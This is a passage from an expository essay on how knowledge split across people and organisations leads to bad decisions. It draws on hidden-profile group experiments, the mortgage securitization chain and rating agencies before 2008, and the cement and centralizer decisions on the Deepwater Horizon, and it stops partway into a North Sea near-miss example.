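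### Why shared facts come up more often

One explanation needs no bias at all. A shared fact has several people who might mention it, and an unshared fact has only one. Suppose each person who holds a fact mentions it with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do. If *n* people hold it, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that the group hears it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

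If *p* is 0.3, a group of four will hear a shared fact 76 percent of the time and an unshared one 30 percent of the time.

This difference is enough to reverse the decision in the election experiment. In the groups whose sheets favored B, A's eight good points were unshared, so a group would hear 2.4 of them on average. Everyone had A's four bad points, so the group would hear about three of those. It would also hear about three of B's four good points but only 1.2 of B's four bad points. A would therefore seem to have more faults than strengths, and B would seem clearly better, even if every member spoke honestly and without favoritism.

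Adding people does not solve the problem if they bring only what everyone already knows. With eight members, the chance of hearing a shared fact rises to 94 percent, while the chance for an unshared fact stays at 30 percent. Lu and colleagues found that larger groups typically talked for longer but spent a greater proportion of the discussion on shared information. A higher *p* would help. If each person mentioned 90 percent of what she knew, the group would hear almost all the shared facts and 90 percent of the unshared ones.

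In Stasser and Titus's model, people tend to mention facts that support the option they currently favor, because they remember those facts more easily and feel that others expect them to argue for that option. In a hidden profile, this makes the group less likely to hear the facts that could change its decision.

In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three tried to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. They spent more of their discussion on shared than unshared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

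Groups may favor shared facts less strongly in discussion than the early experiments suggested. A 2010 meta-analysis of 45 results from 20 publications confirmed that groups discuss more shared than unshared information, but the difference was smaller than expected. It was smaller in hidden-profile tasks than in tasks where the options were equally attractive. Since groups do so badly at hidden profiles, something besides what they choose to discuss must be contributing.

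### Hearing a fact without using it

People may stop looking for facts once they have compared opinions. If everyone starts a meeting by naming a favorite option, members can treat the discussion as a negotiation over whose favorite should win. In a hidden profile, most members start with the same wrong favorite, so they have little to negotiate and may finish before anyone mentions the unshared facts.

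Shared facts also have an advantage because other people can confirm them. When X mentions reason b1, Y and Z can say they have it too, but when she mentions a2, neither can confirm it. Psychologists call this confirmation "social validation" and have found that it makes information seem more accurate and relevant.

Both explanations depend on what happens in a group. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested whether people would choose better without a group. Participants read partial information about job candidates, chose a favorite and then read the transcript of an invented discussion that included all the facts. Most of those whose first facts had been misleading still failed to find the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their first choice as better information than facts that contradicted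 it, which helped explain why they kept it.

The transcript still showed people confirming the shared facts, so social validation could have influenced the readers. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) separated the effect of social validation from that of a reader's first opinion. They gave some participants facts that favored candidate C, while the people in the transcript confirmed facts that favored B. After reading everything, 58 percent of these participants stayed with C, 19 percent switched to B, and 23 percent found the best candidate, A. When the confirmed facts agreed with a participant's first choice, the same share, 58 percent, stayed with it. The sample was small, about 25 people per condition, but the results give no sign that people needed others' support to keep their first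 opinion.

A second experiment replaced the transcript with three lists of facts. Some participants read one list, chose a candidate and then received the other two lists, with as much time as they wanted to study all three. Only 25 percent finally chose the best candidate. Others received all three lists at once and made no early choice, and 78 percent of them chose the best candidate.

This result also counts against another explanation, proposed in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, that people give too much weight to facts they have met several times. People who received all three lists at once saw the shared facts repeated, yet they did about as well as those who read a single list with no repeats, 87 percent of whom chose correctly. With only 15 to 18 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of repetition, but forming an opinion too early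 clearly did more harm.

This can happen even when people aren't stubborn. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people examine a new fact more closely when it conflicts with what they already believe, and so find more wrong with it. An engineer who gets a surprising reading will check the instrument before she doubts the design. That is usually sensible, but if she never checks the instrument after a normal reading, she will catch false alarms more often than falsely reassuring readings.

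The researchers also gave the task to 15 groups of three, and only one solved it. They estimate that almost half of all groups would fail because of their members' first preferences, even if the members shared every fact.

### How much of the failure is forgetting

In most of these experiments, people had to return their notes before the discussion and decide for themselves what made a good candidate, and they lost little by choosing wrong. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, removed the disagreement over values by telling students only whether each of a candidate's characteristics was positive, neutral or negative. Group members earned a dollar for each positive characteristic of the candidate they chose and lost 50 cents for each negative one, so arithmetic determined the best candidate.

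The money did not help groups that had to rely on memory. They chose the best candidate in 2 of 18 decisions, which is worse than guessing. When members could bring their information sheets to the discussion, they chose correctly in all 12 decisions. Practice might have played a part, because the rounds with sheets always came last. But groups in a second experiment did not steadily improve over five rounds in which they relied on memory.

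The students had simply forgotten too much. Lightle and colleagues worked out how much a group would need to remember if its members made no mistakes and told each other everything they recalled. Let *p* be the chance that one person remembers a fact she has read, and *s* the chance that at least one of the four remembers a shared fact, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^4. In one round, candidate A had eight unshared good points and four shared bad ones, while B had four shared good points and four unshared bad ones. On average, the facts the group remembered would favor A only if:

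8*p* − 2*s* > 4*s* − 2*p*

This simplifies to *p* > 0.6*s*, which requires each person to remember about 58 percent of her facts. The students remembered about 33 percent. At that rate, A would look worth about $1.05 and B about $2.50, although the full list made A worth $6 and B $2.

In the second experiment, the researchers cut the characteristics per candidate from 16 to 7. The students remembered 85 percent of their facts correctly, which should have let groups solve 78 percent of the hidden profiles. The groups solved only 14 of 40, or 35 percent. Discussion did help, since only about 5 percent of the students had preferred the best candidate beforehand.

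The main reason was that the students also misremembered 13 percent of their facts. If one person misremembered a shared fact, the others could correct the mistake, and groups corrected 124 of 141 such mistakes. Nobody could correct a mistake about an unshared fact, because nobody else had seen that fact. The shared facts favored the wrong candidate, so the uncorrected mistakes mostly hurt the right one. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded about 67 percent of the time if they could have corrected mistakes about unshared facts equally well.

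This makes the time groups spend on shared facts seem less wasteful, since some of it goes to catching errors. It also makes divided knowledge riskier, because if only one technician knows how hot the dairy's water is, the pump company depends on her to remember the temperature correctly as well as to mention it.

The two sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results about memory. Lightle's students never failed when they had their sheets, even though they had named a favorite before the discussion. But most of Faulmüller's participants who chose a candidate after the first list still failed with all three lists in front of them. A likely reason is that Lightle's students knew exactly what each fact was worth, while Faulmüller's participants had to judge that for themselves, so those who had already chosen could dismiss facts that did not suit their choice. Most warnings at work also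 have to be judged this way, because nobody has assigned them a value in advance.

### What helps

If sharing opinions early keeps groups from pooling what they know, groups should do better when members hold their opinions back. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and Randsley de Moura, 2021) reports a comparison from *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012). In that comparison, 22 percent of groups that began by exchanging preferences solved a hidden profile, against 55 percent of groups that did not. Holding preferences back is easy to try, but almost half of the groups that did so still failed. Members can still judge new facts by preferences they have not shared.

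Real disagreement also helps. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied 135 groups of three that chose among four job candidates. Groups hardly ever found the best candidate when all their members began with the same wrong favorite. They did significantly better when members disagreed, even if every member's first choice was wrong. In *Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) notes that the groups in this study that brought up and repeated more information were more likely to succeed.

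In 1985, Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help but found no benefit. They had far fewer groups, though, so the later result deserves more weight. Lightle's second experiment also suggests that disagreement helps. Groups solved four of eight hidden profiles when the facts split their members between two wrong candidates, compared with four of sixteen when the facts united them behind one. These numbers are too small to be conclusive by themselves.

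Appointing someone to disagree works less reliably. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, found that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more shared and unshared facts than groups that talked freely. But Nicholson and colleagues, who class the procedure as artificial dissent, report that it did not improve the decisions. In an experiment described in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to criticize the favored option, made better decisions than groups that talked freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, and similar experiments suggest the benefit may be smaller when the shared facts are more misleading. The results may be mixed because people can listen to an appointed critic without starting to doubt their own opinion.

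Groups can also rank all the options instead of choosing one. In a 1996 study by Andrea Hollingshead, groups that had to do this shared more information and made better decisions, according to Nicholson and colleagues. A group choosing one candidate can stop as soon as most members like B, but to rank A, B and C it has to discuss each of them. Writing the facts down in an organized way seems to help for a similar reason. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, people who listed and sorted all the information were more likely to identify both the best and the worst option.

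Another proposal is to tell everyone who the expert on each subject is. According to Lightle and colleagues, Gwen Wittenbaum and Ernest Park suggested in 2001 that members would then offer unshared facts more readily, and that others would accept them because they expect an expert to know more. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale provide some indirect support in *Group composition and decision making*. They asked groups of three to identify a suspect in a case. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when the critical clues were unshared. People who know each other may have a better idea of who knows what, though they may also feel freer to speak up.

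Lightle and colleagues point out that naming an expert doesn't correct the expert's mistakes. Someone else needs the same information to do that. They therefore recommend some duplication of effort, such as a second team that learns enough about the first team's work to criticize it. In the sampling model, the group has a 30 percent chance of hearing a fact that only one member knows, and a 51 percent chance if two members know it. Those two members can also check each other.

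Nicholson and colleagues report that two other measures, changing the size of the group and changing the amount of shared information, made no real difference. Training in decision-making led people to exchange more information but did not improve their decisions, which again suggests that getting a fact into the discussion is not enough.

### Hidden profiles outside the laboratory

Most participants in these experiments were students judging imaginary people, so the results might not apply to professionals. The best test of this comes from medical teams. In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000) assembled 24 teams, each with a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student. Before discussing a case, the members separately watched different versions of an interview with an actor playing the patient. Some facts appeared in all three versions and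 others in only one. In half the cases, the correct diagnosis depended on a fact that only one member had seen.

The teams mentioned shared facts more often and made significantly more wrong diagnoses when they faced a hidden profile. According to *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review of research on group diagnosis, the participants' experience did not significantly affect their accuracy. Medical training evidently doesn't prevent the error. But the researchers planted the facts and assembled the teams for the study, so it cannot show how often hospital teams meet such cases.

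*Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on meetings of pediatric cardiologists, points out that one member may be the only person who knows how the patient is currently doing. Meeting by video would not necessarily make that member less likely to share this knowledge. The article notes that in Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis, groups that communicated by computer did about as well as groups that met in person, both at sharing facts that not every member knew and at making decisions.

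Evidence also suggests that information sharing matters outside hidden-profile tasks. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better. This doesn't prove that sharing improved performance, because capable teams may also be better at sharing.

Unshared facts are common, but they make a hidden profile only if they favor a different option from the shared ones, which would rarely happen by chance. Suppose that in the example with options A and B, each member received seven of the eleven reasons at random. She would prefer B only if she got all four reasons for B and three of those for A, which has a chance of 35 in 330, or about 11 percent. The chance that at least two of the three members would prefer B is about 3 percent, and the chance that all three would is roughly 1 in 800. In most ordinary meetings, then,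 a group that discusses only what everyone knows will probably still choose the better option.

However, organizations do not distribute facts at random. At NASA, charts that listed the O-ring damage as acceptable went from one review board to the next, while only the people who had inspected the boosters had seen the black grease between the rings. When reassuring conclusions circulate and the reasons for doubt stay with specialists, hidden profiles could be much more common than they would be by chance, though nobody seems to have measured how common they are.

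Roger Boisjoly told the others about the grease on the night before Challenger's launch, so that part of the discussion resembled the experiments in which people learned every fact and kept their first opinion. Nobody at Marshall could confirm from experience what the grease had looked like. But the experiments left out much of what affected the people on that call. The students had no customer to please and had not approved the candidate before.

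## How knowledge of bad loans was divided along the mortgage chain

The people who handled an American mortgage in the mid-2000s mostly never spoke to one another, because each firm sold the loan, or a claim on it, to the next. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, could tell the managers about the grease on the night before Challenger's launch. In 2006 lenders made $600 billion of subprime loans, which are loans to people with poor credit records. These loans made up 23.5 percent of mortgage lending that year, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis. Most of the subprime loans were packaged into securities.

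### One loan from broker to investor

Suppose a hairdresser buys a second house in 2006 and plans to rent it out. She applies for a mortgage and borrows the down payment from another lender. Her mortgage broker knows this, but he earns a commission only if a lender accepts the mortgage. He writes on the application that she will live in the house, exaggerates her income and leaves out the second loan.

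The lender doesn't check the borrower's income. It sells the loan, with thousands of others, to an investment bank, which turns them into mortgage bonds. The bonds come in layers called tranches. When borrowers stop paying, the lowest tranche loses money first, and the top one loses nothing until the tranches below it are gone. A rating agency, which grades debts by how likely they are to go unpaid, gives about four-fifths of the bonds its best grade, AAA. A lower tranche gets only BBB. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) buys that tranche and perhaps a hundred others like it, then sells investors its own tranches, most of which are also rated AAA.

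| Link | What people there could know | What they passed on | What stood in for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | The borrower's real income and plans | An application form | Her credit score |
| Lender | The loan file and its own audits | An electronic record of each loan | The score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value |
| Investment bank | The loan records and an outside review of a sample | A prospectus with figures for the whole pool | Promises about lending standards |
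| Rating agency's bond group | The characteristics of the pool | A grade for each tranche | The grade |
| CDO manager | The bonds, and sometimes the loan records | A list of bonds | The bonds' grades |
| Rating agency's CDO group | The bonds' grades | A grade for each CDO tranche | An assumption about how far the bonds would fail together |

The substitutes were often accurate but covered less than the buyer needed to know. The hairdresser's credit score showed how she had repaid earlier debts, but not whether she would live in the house. The broker lied, but everyone after him could pass on his form in good faith, so a single chain can contain both concealment and structural secrecy.

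Gorton (2008) argues in *The Panic of 2007* that information was lost as the chain grew longer. An investor in a CDO received reports listing its bonds, but not the loans behind each bond. To value her investment, she would have had to trace perhaps 100 bonds, each backed by thousands of mortgages, and estimate how all of them would respond to a fall in house prices. Gorton considers this practically impossible. He thinks the banks that built the securities understood how they worked and the investors did not, but that neither knew where the losses would end up.

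His simplest example uses a single $100 mortgage. The mortgage bond's lower tranche absorbs the first $20 of losses. A CDO buys the upper tranche, and the CDO's own lower tranche absorbs the next $15, which leaves $65 for the investor at the top. If the borrower defaults and the lender recovers $70, this investor still gets her full $65, so she cannot tell from her payments that the mortgage has lost $30. If the lender recovers less than $65, she bears the entire shortfall below that amount.

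### How a CDO hid shared risk

A CDO could also look safe because its bonds seemed unlikely to fail at the same time. Suppose it holds five bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, and its senior tranche fails only if all five do. The tranche's chance of failing is 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million, if the bonds fail independently, but 5 percent if they always fail together.

Real bonds fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that house prices fall across the country. If they do, each bond has an 80 percent chance of failing, and if they don't, it has about a 1 percent chance. Each bond's overall chance of failing is still 5 percent:

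0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.0105 ≈ 0.05

But the chance that all five fail is now about 0.05 × 0.8^5, or 1.6 percent, which is more than 50,000 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

Someone who receives only the five ratings can't tell these cases apart, because each bond's risk is the same in every case. The pump company's director could combine her teams' findings if each team reported how strong its evidence was. But an analyst rating a CDO also needs to know how likely the bonds are to default together, which even five perfectly accurate ratings don't show.

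### Two groups in one rating agency

The three main rating agencies each divided this problem between two groups of staff, one that rated mortgage bonds and another that rated CDOs. MacKenzie (2011) studied the agencies in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, using 87 interviews and the technical documents of the time.

The bond group tested whether a tranche would survive a severe slump. At Standard & Poor's, a AAA tranche had to withstand defaults like those of the Great Depression. This test partly accounted for the risk that many borrowers would default together, but it gave no figure for how closely the bonds were linked. The CDO group needed such a figure, called a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated bonds and 1 for bonds that rise and fall together. It accepted the bond group's ratings and put them into a model designed for corporate debt. For bonds backed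 by the same type of loan, Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3, and Moody's used a similar figure. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that there was too little data on mortgage bonds for a reliable estimate, and that consistency with the corporate figure had influenced the choice.

Another interviewee said that CDOs made from BBB bonds would not have been worth building at a correlation of 0.5. Around 2006, specialists at one agency worked upward from the mortgages and got a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote up the result because they knew their method was crude and rating these CDOs was not their responsibility.

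The division of labour also led the agencies to count the benefits of diversification twice. A bond backed by mortgages from many states is less exposed to a slump in one city, and the bond group's ratings reflected that. The CDO group then gave more credit for mixing many bonds. But those bonds already contained mortgages from all over the country, so the main remaining danger was a national fall in house prices, which mixing bonds could not remove.

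MacKenzie supports this explanation by comparing mortgage CDOs with CDOs made of tranches of other corporate CDOs. A single group rated both layers of the corporate products and traced the risk down to the underlying companies' debts. This made the products less profitable, and they never became nearly as common. The agencies earned fees from both kinds of CDO, so fees alone do not explain the difference. It may be partly because tracing a CDO back to individual mortgages took much more computing.

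CDOs also displaced the outside investors who had examined the loans most closely. Buyers of BBB tranches used to ask for the individual loan records, sometimes spent a week studying them, and could demand changes to the pool. By 2005 and 2006, CDOs were buying about 90 percent of those tranches, and their managers often had less than a day to study the loans. A manager who disliked the loans still had to buy something, because he couldn't create a CDO and earn fees otherwise.

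Standard & Poor's assumed in its model that about 0.5 percent of BBB bonds would default within three years. By July 2009, 56 percent of the BBB subprime bonds issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the rating agencies had seen the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it to earn fees. His evidence is weaker on whether they had knowingly lowered their standards for the mortgage bonds themselves, because he had interviewed mainly CDO specialists. He notes that emails released by a Senate subcommittee showed pressure over market share and some private doubts about ratings.

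### Who knew that particular loans were bad

The lenders had much better evidence about individual borrowers. In September 2004, the head of Countrywide, a large lender, wrote to his executives about a "clear deterioration" in the quality of new loans, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*. Some lenders suppressed the evidence they had. At New Century, a large subprime lender, quality-control staff found severe errors in the loans they audited, according to *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. The chief operating officer recommended removing their results from the tools that tracked loan performance, and the company later closed the department. New Century's managers chose to discard information they already had, which is closer to concealment than to structural secrecy.

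A firm could also catch bad loans without protecting the next buyer. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that bought mortgages, discovered fraudulent loans from the lender First Beneficial. First Beneficial bought the loans back and resold them to Ginnie Mae, a government agency that Fannie Mae had not warned. Fannie Mae later had to pay restitution.

Lenders may also never have collected some information. Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig tested this in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010). They studied subprime loans that required few documents from borrowers. Lenders could sell these loans more easily if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. A borrower with a score of 621 is hardly different from one with 619, yet loans just above the line defaulted roughly 10 to 25 percent more often than loans just below it. Keys and colleagues concluded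 that lenders asked fewer questions when they expected to sell the loan.

In 2014, Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman argued instead that lenders used a credit score of 620 as a rule of thumb for deciding which applicants to examine closely, whether or not they planned to sell the loans. If Keys and colleagues are right, the chain weakened lenders' reasons to learn about borrowers, without anyone needing to hide anything. Even pooling everyone's records would not have recovered information the lenders had never asked for.

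Clayton Holdings, a firm that checked loans for investment banks, had more direct evidence about the loans. *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (Beal, 2010), given by a senior vice president of the firm, explains its methods. A bank considering a pool of loans chose a sample, usually 10 to 20 percent. Clayton generally compared each file in the sample with the lender's own guidelines. It passed loans that met them, gave a middle grade to loans with enough strengths to make up for a shortcoming, and failed the rest. The bank could waive a failure and buy the loan anyway.

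Between early 2006 and mid-2007, Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans and found that 54 percent met the guidelines, according to HousingWire's *Rating agencies disregarded mortgage quality risks, former Clayton exec says*. HuffPost reported that the firm flagged 255,802 loans, or about 28 percent, and that banks waived the failures of 100,653 of them. About 18 percent apparently earned the middle grade, and Beal points out that even a failing grade did not mean a borrower was unlikely to pay, so HousingWire misread the grades when it called all the loans that fell short of the guidelines "bad loans". A good loan could fail over a missing document, and lax enough lender guidelines could let a terrible one pass.

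Investors did not see these results. The reports belonged to the banks, and Beal knew of none that had gone to investors or rating agencies as part of a sale. Banks used the findings to negotiate lower prices for the pools, according to testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, testified that the rating agencies had rejected evidence of the loans' poor quality, so the banks were not solely responsible for investors' lack of information.

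Clayton's knowledge was incomplete too. The banks generally did not tell it whether they had picked a sample at random or targeted risky loans, so it could not judge what its findings meant for the rest of the pool. It also did not know which loans the banks bought, or whether those loans went into securities.

To see what investors were missing, suppose a bank reviews a random sample of 100 loans from a pool of 1,000, and 28 fail. The bank waives 11 of the failures and rejects the other 17 loans. The 900 unreviewed loans probably include about 252 that would also fail. The bank buys 983 loans, of which about 263 are bad. Rejecting the 17 loans has reduced the share of bad loans only from about 28 percent to 27 percent.

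The bank had all the information it needed to make this calculation, so its silence toward investors looks more like concealment than structural secrecy. Intent is harder to establish, because an employee who kept the reports private was following normal practice. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) also considered whether some banks had done more than stay silent. Its minutes from that October record a motion to refer UBS and other issuers to the authorities over possibly misleading statements about lending standards.

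False records are harder to explain innocently. In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (2015), Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin compared what sellers told investors about loans with other records on the same borrowers. The sellers had given false information about the borrower's stake in the house for 7 to 14 percent of loans, for example by leaving out a second loan like the hairdresser's. These loans defaulted about 70 percent more often than similar ones, yet pools that contained them did not sell at a discount. Piskorski and colleagues concluded that the false information probably entered late in the chain, which suggests that it came from financial firms more than from borrowers.

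In *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (2016), John Griffin and Gonzalo Maturana found that about 48 percent of the loans they studied had at least one of three signs of misreporting: an unreported second loan, a false claim that the owner lived in the property, or an inflated valuation. This figure is higher than the other study's partly because it includes valuations, which are harder to prove false because they have to be compared with another estimate. In both studies, whoever knowingly entered false information was concealing the truth. But the lie could affect distant investors because later buyers relied on the record and had little contact with anyone who knew the borrower.

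### Did everyone simply expect house prices to rise?

Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012) that accounts like these exaggerate how much information investors lacked. They say investors had plenty of information about the loans and lost money because nearly everyone was too optimistic about house prices. In 2005, for example, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated that a pool of subprime loans would lose about 17 percent of its value if house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years. The analysts understood quite well what a slump would do, but they gave that scenario only a 5 percent chance.

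Foote and colleagues also point out that insiders were among the biggest losers. According to MacKenzie, Citigroup wrote off $34.1 billion on mortgage CDOs and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion, although both banks built such CDOs on a huge scale. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager, made $15 billion for his fund in 2007, mainly by betting against subprime mortgages, so an outsider could evidently learn enough to see trouble coming. The banks kept many of the top tranches because these paid too little interest to attract buyers, so their losses are weaker evidence of what they believed.

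In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong looked for better evidence of what insiders believed. They compared the home purchases and sales of about 400 mortgage securitization managers with those of lawyers and of analysts who covered other industries. If the managers had known that a crash was coming, they should have sold their houses or put off buying. On average they did neither, and many bought a second home or a bigger one during the boom.

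This is good evidence that most of them did not secretly expect a crash. It doesn't show that they were honest about individual loans, since a manager could know that a pool contained false records and still expect rising prices to cover the losses. It also doesn't show whether managers saw the worrying evidence and stayed optimistic or never saw it because of structural secrecy, as they would have bought houses in either case.

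Optimism explains the CDO ratings less well. In a typical subprime deal, the tranches below AAA made up about 19 to 24 percent of the total. A loss of 17 percent would have wiped out most of them without causing losses in the AAA tranche. But a CDO made of the BBB tranches would have lost nearly everything, including its own AAA tranche. Anyone who accepted Lehman's 5 percent chance of a slump should have given the CDO's AAA tranche close to a 5 percent chance of failing. Standard & Poor's model gave AAA mortgage bonds a 0.008 percent chance of failing over three years, about 600 times smaller.

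These facts pass the counterfactual test because each was known to someone before the crash, and together they would have alarmed even a reader who thought a slump unlikely. The losses also fit this explanation. By July 2009, only 0.1 percent of AAA subprime bonds issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted, while more than 80 percent of mortgage CDOs issued in 2007 had had an event of default, as defined in their contracts.

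One group at the investment bank Morgan Stanley lost money this way even though its traders had bet $2 billion that BBB mortgage bonds would fail. The bet required regular payments, which they began to cover in late 2006 by insuring about $16 billion of top CDO tranches. Those tranches depended largely on the same kind of bonds, and the bank lost $9 billion on the trade. MacKenzie says that a correlation specialist in another section would have seen the danger immediately, so the two sections together had the knowledge to avoid the loss.

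Optimism about house prices therefore explains much of the lending and why so many people bought mortgage bonds, but structural secrecy better explains why they treated CDOs made from the riskiest of those bonds as almost perfectly safe.

### What later disclosure rules changed

Trading brought some of the scattered knowledge together before regulators did. In January 2006 banks launched the ABX, a set of indices that let traders bet on groups of 20 subprime bonds at a published price. Gorton argues that the indices combined traders' separate views of the bonds for the first time. When the indices fell sharply in 2007, everyone could see that the bonds were in trouble, but not which firms would bear the losses.

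Congress and regulators later tried to give investors the evidence itself. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to require more information about the loans behind mortgage bonds. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2014, anyone who offers these bonds to the public must file standardized, computer-readable data on every loan. A separate rule requires that the findings of outside reviewers such as Clayton be published for any bonds that are to be rated, including those sold privately.

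The rule on loan data doesn't cover private sales, which issuers have mostly used since the crisis. Neither rule requires anyone to estimate how likely the bonds are to fail together, so a CDO investor would still have to do that. Outside reviewers can also miss false information. Beal told the commission that Clayton did not check whether the information in a loan file was authentic. If the hairdresser's loan were part of a public offering today, an investor could look it up, but would read that she lived in the house unless someone had checked the broker's form.

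## Divided responsibility on the Deepwater Horizon

The companies that drilled the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico could share what they knew more easily than the firms in the mortgage chain, because many of their staff worked on the same rig. But much of the evidence that the well was unsafe never left the company or team that had it. On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded on the rig, the Deepwater Horizon. Eleven men died, and oil spilled into the Gulf for 87 days.

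### The companies and the well

BP designed the well and made the main decisions about it. BP hired Transocean, whose crew ran the rig, and Halliburton, which supplied the cement. Two BP managers called well site leaders took turns supervising the work on the rig, while most of BP's engineers worked onshore. The Minerals Management Service, a federal agency, approved BP's plans.

By 20 April the crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well. Another rig would come later to start production. During drilling, a heavy liquid called mud fills a well, and its weight keeps oil and gas out. The crew planned to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, so the cement at the bottom of the well had to hold back the oil and gas instead. To check the cement, they ran a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for leaks. If the cement failed later,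 they could close the well with the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed.

The most detailed account of what went wrong is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), which Fred Bartlit and his team wrote for the National Oil Spill Commission, appointed by President Obama. They concluded that the blowout preventer could not have saved the eleven men, because gas had already passed it when the crew tried to close it. It could still have limited the spill, and investigators disagree about why it didn't. In its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blamed poor maintenance for the failure of an automatic closing system. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, blamed buckled drill pipe, according to ISHN's *CSB says another Deepwater Horizon-like accident could occur unless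 industry makes changes* (2014).

### Halliburton's cement tests

Halliburton mixed nitrogen into the cement to make it lighter, because BP feared that heavier cement would crack the rock around the well. The nitrogen bubbles had to stay small and evenly spread while the cement hardened, or oil and gas might leak through it. The foamed cement was supposed to weigh 14.5 pounds per gallon. If a hardened sample was much denser, the gas had escaped or the laboratory had not foamed the cement properly.

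| Approximate date of test | Weight at top and bottom of sample (pounds per gallon) | When Halliburton told BP |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 and 17.6 | Not before the blowout |
| 17 February | 15.9 and 15.9 | 8 March |
| 13 April | 15.7 and 15.1 | Never |
| 18 April | 15.0 and 15.0 | 26 April, six days after the blowout |

The first three results were clear failures. Halliburton later argued that its laboratory had done the third test incorrectly and that the fourth was a pass. But Bartlit's team found no evidence that any Halliburton engineer had looked at the fourth result before the company pumped the cement. Chevron ran nine tests of the same recipe for the commission and never produced a stable foam.

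BP had received one bad result six weeks before the blowout. According to City A.M.'s *Report shows Halliburton and BP knew of well risks*, Bartlit wrote that neither company acted on it. But Halliburton had given BP only the figures, without explaining what a good result would look like or whether this one had failed. A BP representative later said, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests." BP's problem was the reverse of NASA's, where headquarters had received conclusions without the evidence behind them.

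BP had reasons to ask what the figures meant. In 2007, a consultant had told the company that Halliburton's laboratory reports were hard to evaluate and often incomplete. On 8 March 2010, one of BP's specialists warned that the type of mud in the well could make foamed cement unstable. BP's engineers were also so unhappy with Jesse Gagliano, the Halliburton engineer who handled the tests, that they had asked for someone else.

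Nobody has established whether Halliburton withheld the worst results deliberately. Bartlit's team thought the people who approved the recipe might not have known about the results, might not have understood their importance, or might not have considered them serious enough.

With all the test results and an explanation of them, BP could have demanded a new cement recipe, though this might not have prevented the blowout. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana agreed that the cement was unstable but found that this had not caused the disaster. In its view, the cement had flowed to the wrong place through a break near the bottom of the well's steel casing, which a better recipe would not have prevented. The test results would still have given people on the rig a reason to doubt the cement.

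### The centralizers

Devices called centralizers hold the steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. If the casing lies too close to one side, the cement may leave channels of mud that oil and gas can later flow through.

In January BP planned to use at least 11 centralizers, but its engineers began ordering them only at the end of March, when the supplier had six in stock. On 15 April Gagliano warned BP about channels and recommended 21 centralizers. BP sent 15 more to the rig the next day. John Guide, who led BP's team for the well from Houston, then decided not to use them because BP had had trouble with that design. He also mentioned time and cost. A BP engineer wrote "who cares, it's done, end of story" to a colleague.

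Nobody at BP told Gagliano about the decision, and he learned of it third-hand. He emailed BP to ask whether he should run his computer model again, but got no reply. He ran it anyway and sent the results on 18 April. The model predicted channels, but the report showed them on page 23 as jagged lines in a diagram, with no explanation.

Guide's team knew about the warning and overruled it, but Transocean's crew never learned that Halliburton had recommended more than six centralizers. The crew could not have improved the cement once it was in place, but knowing about the warning might have made them more suspicious when they tested the cement.

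### A near miss in the North Sea

In December 2009, another Transocean crew narrowly avoided a blowout in the North Sea by closing their well. They had run a negative pressure test and judged it successful, but gas entered the well while they were replacing mud with seawater.

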